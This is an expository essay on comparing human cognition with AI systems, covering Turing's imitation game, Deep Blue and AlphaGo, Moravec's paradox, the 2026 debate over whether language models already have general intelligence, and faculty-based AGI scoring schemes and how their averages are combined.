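# Comparing Human Cognition with Computer Systems on Technical and Social Tasks

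## What is compared when people are compared with computers

Comparing human cognition with computer systems means giving people and machines the same mental tasks, measuring how well each performs, and asking what the results reveal about their underlying abilities. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers all take part. The tasks range from proving theorems and writing programs to guessing what a friend is feeling or haggling over a price. Most of the machines compared today are language models, which engineers train on large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and take actions.

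### The basic terms, on a trip to Lisbon

Suppose a family asks both a person and a language model to plan four days in Lisbon for two parents and a grandmother who has trouble walking, on a budget of 1,500 euros. A task consists of a request like this, the working conditions, and some way of judging the result. Parts of this task are checkable, since anyone can add up the prices or find out whether a train runs on Sunday. Other parts are open-ended, because it takes judgment to decide whether the plan makes for a good holiday, and the family has probably not mentioned everything it wants.

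A cognitive faculty is a broad mental ability, such as memory or reasoning, and one task usually draws on several. Planning a trip to Lisbon, for example, requires keeping the budget in mind, putting the days in a workable order, and recognizing that a grandmother who says she doesn't mind the stairs very likely does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sorts human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The team offers the list as a starting point, and thinks it likely that some parts of human cognition will not matter for machines and that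 machines will have processes people lack. Researchers also have to infer which faculties produced a result, because a good plan for Lisbon could come from careful planning or from having absorbed many published itineraries.

To judge the model's plan by human standards, a researcher needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task. A professional travel agent would give a different baseline from a hundred ordinary adults. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions as the machine. The machine's score on each faculty is then the percentage of that sample it outperforms.

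Real baselines can be much more limited. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build useful AI systems, two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use a programming assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the automated builder they were compared with. The automated builder trailed the better of the two people on most tasks. This is a reasonable way to find out what a person adds to a model, but it doesn't show what people can do alone. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that any claim of "human-level" performance depends on the test and on which people took it.

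A bare language model plans a family's trip to Lisbon from what it learned in training, and may send them to a museum that closed last year. An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps. It can open a web browser, look up the museum's hours, compare fares and revise the plan. In a test, the harness is the software around the model that controls what input the model receives, what it may keep in memory and which tools it has. A better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

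Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting a model with the gain from using tools is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may be hard to separate. They argue that people in the baseline should at least get the same tools. Even then, a tool can change what a test measures. If a system looks up the date of a battle online, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory.

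### Ability, method and feeling

If the model's plan is as good as the person's, the model can do the task, but it may not do it the way people do. The person may have pictured the grandmother halfway up a steep street, while the model may have reached the same advice by a different method. Whether the model felt anything, as the person may have felt boredom or pleasure, is a separate question. This report covers ability and method, and takes no position on feeling.

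Studying ability and studying method also require different evidence. Scores against a baseline are evidence about ability, and the ten-faculty scheme deliberately covers only what a system accomplishes, not how. To study method, researchers have to compare the pattern of answers in detail, as *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends, using practices that cognitive scientists developed for testing models of the mind. If people tend to forget the baggage fee and a model tends to invent tram lines, equal average scores would not show the difference.

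### From the imitation game to language models

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Researchers have since run versions of the game with language models.

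Typing keeps looks and voice out of Turing's game, but the game still tests both ability and likeness to people. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing explains that a machine in the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet is "very different from what a man does", but he thought this needn't worry anyone if the machine played the game well. That is a fair reply for a machine that passes, but when one fails, we can't tell from the game whether it lacked the ability or only failed to seem human. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question about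 machines.

Turing ended by suggesting two starting points, an abstract activity like chess and the use of sense organs and spoken English, and recommended trying both. Computers mastered chess first, without the general intelligence some people had expected it to require. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled that forecast after the world champion, Garry Kasparov, met the computer Deep Blue in 1996. Deep Blue lost that match 4–2 but won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, evaluating 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. The program could not converse, and Davis pointed out that it could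 not even answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

The argument over what this meant shows how easily people mix up ability, method and feeling. In February 1996 the New York Times gathered opinions for a story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had studied human problem solving for decades, based his view on method. He held that Deep Blue was thinking because, like a human player, it threw out useless lines without searching them all. The philosopher John Searle answered that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move.

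A year later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott took a third position in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He rejected the complaint that the machine only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the firing of a single neuron is as blind as anything in Deep Blue. His criticism was that the machine was too narrow, since it could not recognize a chess piece, let alone pick one up. Simon, Searle and McDermott were largely answering different questions.

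Computers took another two decades to beat a top player at Go, an ancient board game with some 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, by four games to one. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, recorded the match game by game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) and described the program's method in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, reinforcing whatever led to wins. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines of play. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to professional commentators but proved decisive. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, until that move persuaded him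 it was creative. McDermott's complaint still applied, though, because AlphaGo could do nothing but play Go.

That complaint is much harder to make about a language model. Hassabis reports that a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Models have since gone well beyond contest problems, and they can also discuss poetry and draft the Lisbon plan. So the dispute is now about how uneven their abilities are, rather than how narrow. Researchers call these abilities jagged because they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, with no obvious rule for which is which.

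### Moravec's paradox

The best-known candidate for such a rule is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates this with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at the photograph task until the 2010s.

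Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for something like a billion years, so those skills are highly refined, run mostly outside awareness, and feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are not very good at it, so matching them should be less difficult for a machine. By the same reasoning, judging other people's motives is an old skill and should be harder to automate than algebra, which is recent. If that is right, machines should do better at technical work than at social work.

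The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts nearly all of this. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he observes that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers ignore these tasks because they find them dull or hopeless, so the tasks that remain are necessarily those that are easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan also suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill but relies on the older mechanisms Moravec admired. Problems thought to be hard for computers can also become easier. Computer vision improved abruptly around 2012, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

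The sampling objection seems to me decisive against the paradox as a law for predicting which abilities machines will get next.

How hard a task is for people tells you little about how hard it is for a machine, which is close to how Erdil puts it. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly plan a weekend away, but you can't assume the same of a computer without checking.

### The AI effect

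The AI effect, people's tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence once machines have it, further complicates the comparison. In 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times "I used to think chess required thought" and said he now realized it did not. In the same story, which The Spokesman-Review carried, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go.

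*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin on whether reading about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. They listed ten attributes that machines share, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to people, such as having a personality or being moral. About 800 participants read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. They did not rate the shared attributes lower, although Santoro and Monin had predicted that they would.

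Changing one's mind after a computer passes a test can be reasonable. Hofstadter predicted that unbeatable chess would require general intelligence. Deep Blue refuted that prediction, and he was right to conclude that chess requires less than he had thought. It is more suspicious when a critic names a new test after every defeat and never states what passing it would prove.

### Four views, and where they part

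Some researchers hold that computer systems already have general intelligence, the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, because the best language models show as much breadth as anyone requires of a person. Others hold that a system is not general until it has certain human abilities that are still missing, however high its other scores. These two groups disagree partly because they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. A third group holds that intelligence has no single scale, so "human level" is meaningful only for a specified task and group of people. A fourth holds that human thinking is a different kind of thing from what a computer does, and that equal scores would not make the two alike.

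Their supporters disagree about the following questions:

- When does a difference in scores show a difference in ability, rather than in the tools, the wording or the people in the baseline?
- Does success on checkable technical problems carry over to long, open-ended projects?
- Can a machine learn something unfamiliar from a few examples, and retain it?
- How much of intelligence depends on seeing, moving and handling physical things?
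- When a model correctly states what somebody believes or feels, has it worked that out, or has it matched a familiar pattern?
- Does skill at persuading, comforting or negotiating amount to social understanding?
- Will the present gaps close as systems improve, or do some of them mark a lasting limit?

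## The view that computer systems already have general intelligence

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave an early statement of the first view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its operators could program it for many different jobs. Similarly, the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, but they could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages. The pair were most impressed that a user could describe a task the designers had never thought of, perhaps with a few examples, and the model would do it competently without further training.

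The version of this view that drew the most replies appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, writing in their subtitle that "the evidence is clear". The four are the philosopher of science Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They reached this position after a year of discussion at the University of California San Diego.

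### What general intelligence does not require

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They take this to involve both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They give no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead they point out that people clearly have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however well it calculates.

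Next they reject four requirements that they think critics wrongly set for general intelligence, as Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the argument. They say it doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own specialties. It also doesn't require mastery of every cognitive task, because no individual has that. We don't consider humans less intelligent for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Nor does general intelligence require a design like the human brain's or superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond those of people.

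The argument depends heavily on these exclusions. Everyone makes stupid mistakes, so a single one does not rule out general intelligence. Screenshots of models making such mistakes are nonetheless a popular argument against machine intelligence.

### One standard for people and machines

The argument's central rule is that we should judge machines by the same standard as people. We infer other people's understanding from how they talk, behave and solve problems rather than by looking inside their heads, and no single test settles the matter.

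Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level tested by Turing's game. In one study of that game, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second tier is expert work, which includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough for general intelligence because very few people reach the third. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is at least relevant to the third tier.

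They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide. That is true, but we know how human abilities go together, so when a stranger passes a law exam, we can assume a great deal else about them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who also argue that models already have general intelligence, concede that a model's success on such an exam tells us less than a person's, because its training is often tuned to the kinds of questions on the test. A fair judge would therefore want to see a machine do many more things, including ordinary ones that nobody bothers to test in people. I think this is the weakest point in the argument, though more testing could fix it.

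### Four objections and the replies

Language models confidently state falsehoods, which is usually called hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and that newer models invent less. In the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Elisa Freschi objected that this comparison relies on loose wording, since models make mistakes completely unlike human ones. Another reader noted that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their answers may be unreliable, and claimed that a model's errors are unpredictable. Errors alone don't rule out general intelligence, but a machine that couldn't tell where it was likely to be wrong would lack a mental ability that people have.

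**Recombined training data.** Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. According to anonymous notes on their article, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues dismiss such predictions, describing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as dogma.

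The prediction of failure has done badly. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on another philosophy blog, argued that models can interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. The contributor saw no reason to expect original proofs, but models produced some spectacular ones before the end of the year. Another contributor doubted that the distinction was usable, because a model's inputs vary in so many ways at once that nearly every new question falls outside the examples it has seen. The proofs don't show that models understand what they write, but if models are only recombining what they have seen, recombination can achieve much more than the critics expected.

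Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body. They say most people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner, writing at Daily Nous, found the Hawking example unfair because Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. Conner added that people who think bodies matter are usually concerned with getting feedback from the world and adapting to it.

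Daniel Story noticed a more awkward problem in the same thread. The argument defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Yet when critics bring this up, the authors accuse them of a bias toward humans. Story seems to be right. The radio alien example shows that something can be intelligent without moving, but not that a system that can't move can do almost everything people can.

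Present models have little autonomy and mostly wait for someone to give them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked, and say that such an oracle would still count as intelligent. A contributor at Leiter Reports replied that nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar situation, so a general system would have to work out for itself what was worth doing. If it can't, the contributor argued, the generality belongs to its user. Another contributor answered that models are passive largely by design, because companies don't want them to develop unpredictable goals, and that researchers have already built experimental agents that set their own goals.

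The oracle comparison is more persuasive here than its critics acknowledge. An employee who does excellent work on any request without ever proposing anything can be frustrating, but we wouldn't usually call them unintelligent.

### Is it fair to judge both by what they do?

Other critics reject judging people and models by a single standard. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a short reply in Nature, argues that Chen and colleagues compare people and models by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces intelligent behavior, and we have no explanation for that behavior other than intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what models do, and that to establish AGI,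 someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behavior.

No machine could pass this test, because some mechanism produces everything a machine does, and a complete description of that mechanism would always count against the machine. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same rule would count against us. McDermott's answer to the complaint about Deep Blue's blind search also applies here. "Predicting the next token" describes what engineers train a model to do, but doesn't explain how the model does it. Bergen admits of the field's achievements that "we do not understand why we were successful."

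The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point at Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in good output. Maudlin also argues that it is reasonable to use background knowledge about how a machine came about before concluding anything from its conversation. You can normally tell real fruit at a glance, but you would look harder if you knew that many people were making convincing imitations.

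The look-up table example shows that behavior can't prove intelligence, but not that language models resemble the table. Maudlin also says that language models demonstrate how compact an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Evidence about how models reach their answers would help more than thought experiments. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to give a confident rating even if the material they received flagged the uncertainty. This difference in method also makes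 the models' judgment worse. However, this is only one task, and a system can be overconfident about news sources and still have general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed early AI solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly fast recombination of existing techniques, but those problems were isolated and sometimes obscure, and the larger results came later.

### The charge of circularity

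In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks Chen and colleagues' argument fails because of its definition of general intelligence, whatever the evidence. They define it as the ability to do cognitive tasks, which is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also finds the definition too broad. Someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that a nugget is gold, because pyrite would also pass. A definition of intelligence should likewise distinguish intelligence from imitations of it. Feser proposes defining it as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

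Chen and colleagues could easily avoid the circularity by dropping the word "cognitive" and listing the tasks, as they partly do. The complaint about breadth is more serious, but the gold example can be used against it. People could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, because the two behave differently under further tests, and Feser doesn't say which further test a machine must fail.

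Feser thinks no test is needed to show that computers lack intelligence. He argues that their methods can only imitate it, just as a stage magician's methods can only imitate magic, however impressive the show. But a model that outputs a correct proof has really produced one, whereas the magician only appears to saw someone in half. Readers of Feser's blog asked whether there was anything a computer would never be able to do for lack of real intelligence. Without an answer, his position makes no prediction that comparing abilities could check.

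Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities, makes a different charge of circularity. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) says that engineers build language models to seem intelligent, so judging them by that same standard proves little. This is a strong objection to the conversational tier, where the whole task is to seem human. It is weaker against expert work, and Salvaggio grants that a program either runs or doesn't.

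### Is it even a good question?

In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus objects more to the question than to the answer. Magnus complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that came into use for something beyond ordinary AI and that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence. Chen and colleagues separate the two ideas, but the label still brings to mind the robots of science fiction. Magnus also thinks that "human-level intelligence" names a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

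The first complaint is about presentation, and more careful wording would fix it. The second is more serious, because Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that it doesn't exist. A reader who doesn't share that assumption has no reason to accept their conclusion.

### Company claims in autumn 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, illustrated Magnus's worry about the label. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted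 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, suggests that this was his second such announcement that year. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

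These claims resemble the one in Nature, but OpenAI defines AGI differently. Its charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Chen and colleagues require only the breadth and depth expected of an individual person, and they treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence rather than part of its definition. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still think Brockman was wrong.

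In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase "smarter than humans" refers to and which abilities it covers. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Chen and colleagues could agree with Walsh and still hold their position, because they never required a machine to do everything a child can.

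## The view that some human abilities are still missing

Other researchers expect a machine to match people at certain ordinary things. They treat general intelligence as a set of faculties, and hold that a system lacks it if any one of them is badly deficient. For example, an assistant might plan a family's four days in Lisbon better than any travel agent, but not remember them the next morning. Chen and colleagues could count that as one weakness among many strengths. On the faculty view, the assistant lacks something general intelligence requires, and planning even better trips wouldn't make up for it.

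Anyone who holds this view needs a list of faculties and a rule for combining the scores. Both are contentious.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The best-known list of human abilities comes from a century of research on intelligence tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others, and he proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that later researchers found the same pattern in many populations, with one factor typically accounting for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. That leaves much of the variation unexplained, and two people with the same overall score can differ a good deal in, say, memory and speed.

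The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges abilities in three layers to capture both facts. General ability is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they build up through learning and experience. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov et al., 2026) summarizes evidence that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while knowledge peaks later and lasts longer, which is one reason to treat them as separate abilities. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short string of digits or finding a path through a maze.

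Psychologists arrived at these layers mainly through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The model therefore describes how people differ from one another, and was never meant to list the components of minds in general. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

### Ten domains at 10 percent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted the model for machines in *A Definition of AGI*. The 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose work helped shape the model. They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. Their test covers ten domains, each worth 10 percent, and a system must score 100 percent to qualify. They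 leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body.

Each domain consists of smaller abilities, many with a stated pass mark. To earn the 2 percent for common sense, for example, a system must get more than 85 percent on a published test of everyday physical reasoning and more than 80 percent on one of everyday morality, without searching the web. For inductive reasoning, the team used private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that require working out the rule behind a pattern. A system below the human median gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets 1 percent, and one at the 90th percentile or above gets 2 percent. The team scored versions in words and in pictures separately, so induction is worth 4 percent in all. Some abilities have only sample questions, and the team accepts that different graders may reach different totals.

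The results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were as follows.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
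| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 58 percent. Neither total means that the model was about as capable as a person at that percentile, and 100 percent is a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. Few readers of the paper would get full marks, which require competition-level algebra, some multivariate calculus and a place in the top tenth on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, not merely someone with a college degree.

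The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. In these tests, an examiner presents something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or an invented cipher, then starts a new session and asks about it, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-5 could work with long documents while it had access to them, but it earned no marks for remembering material later.

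Users can work around this by pasting a whole project into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, or by connecting the model to a search tool that looks up facts it would otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. This is a fair warning against judging a system from a short demonstration. But people also keep diaries and look things up, and few people would call that a contortion. If a workaround did everything that a good memory does, it would be hard to explain why it shouldn't count as memory.

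These scores are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026, according to an archived copy. In October 2025 they had predicted that no system was likely to reach 100 percent within a year, but without a new official score it is hard to say how close any came.

The closest thing to an update is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares published results for GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence. The society concluded that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. It also reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. That result would not raise the mathematics score on the Hendrycks scale above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already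 had full marks. Someone who thinks general intelligence is a set of faculties will see this as a strength of the scale.

### Google DeepMind's version

The DeepMind framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten parts, but it divides the mind differently. It counts attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition as separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social cognition across common sense, vision and reasoning, with only 2 percent for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed across every faculty instead of listing it as one, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

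Their protocol has three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in format and in difficulty for people.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the representative sample of adults that serves as the human baseline.
3. Plot where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty, and state how uncertain each estimate is.

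They describe three imaginary systems to show how to read the results. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty, so it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. The second is above the median on all ten faculties and should do well in many settings. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, which would match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures everything people can do.

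The second profile is demanding, because half of the sample is by definition below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than half unless the same people are in the top half on every faculty. Most adults would therefore have the first profile, the one with "significant cognitive weaknesses". For related reasons, some researchers doubt that people are general either. A low minimum for each faculty would fit the idea of a missing ability better than the median does.

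The framework included no scores for any real system, largely because good tests did not exist for half the abilities on its list. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. So when a company reports record scores in mathematics and coding, we may learn little about several of the abilities that are supposed to matter.

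### How the scores add up

A system that scored 90 percent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth would have an ordinary average of (9 × 90 + 0) / 10, or 81 percent. So would a system that scored 81 percent in every domain. Using that average to measure progress treats the two systems as equally close to general intelligence, as if strength in nine domains could make up for having no ability in the tenth.

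The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, gives a different result. The first system has a zero among its scores, so the product and the mean are both 0. The second system still gets 81 percent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls the assumption behind the ordinary average "compensability" and uses the generalized mean to vary it. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is:

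M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. The two imaginary systems compare like this:

| Value of p | Nine scores of 90%, one of 0% | Ten scores of 81% |
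|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 81% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 81% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 81% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 81% |

Choosing an average means taking a philosophical position on whether a mind can lack a faculty and still be mostly general. Fourati thinks it can't, but also finds the strictest averages too harsh to register real progress, and so proposes averaging the results for every exponent p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent, the figure in the early version, to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 percent.

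Fourati supports the lower numbers by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced scores that didn't match.

Scores close to zero also cause a technical problem. Calculating the harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, which is impossible if one is 0, so Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect one millionth of full marks. This makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16 percent instead of 0, and the first imaginary system's 23 percent. If that system scored 1 percent in the tenth domain, its geometric mean would be 57 percent, although its ordinary average would barely change. It's hard to believe that such a small improvement could bring any mind more than halfway to general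 intelligence. The jump is especially awkward because the Hendrycks tests award marks in coarse steps, so a zero on a test may only mean that a system fell short of the pass mark.

The result also depends on how finely the domains are divided. GPT-5 scored 70 percent of the available marks for on-the-spot reasoning but none for adaptation, the ability to notice that a rule has changed. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, the score fell to 19 percent with the abilities weighted and to 5 percent without weights. If the domains are divided finely enough, everyone scores zero on something, so Chen and colleagues' point that no individual masters every cognitive task is a good reply to a rule this strict.

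People who have been blind from birth are also a counterexample. They could score 0 for visual processing, which would make their geometric mean 0, yet nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Fourati must therefore mean that no *essential* faculty can be missing, and no formula can identify which ones are essential. Long-term memory is a better candidate than sight, because without it a system can't build on what it did last week. Even so, people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. They need help with daily life, but they can reason and hold a conversation.

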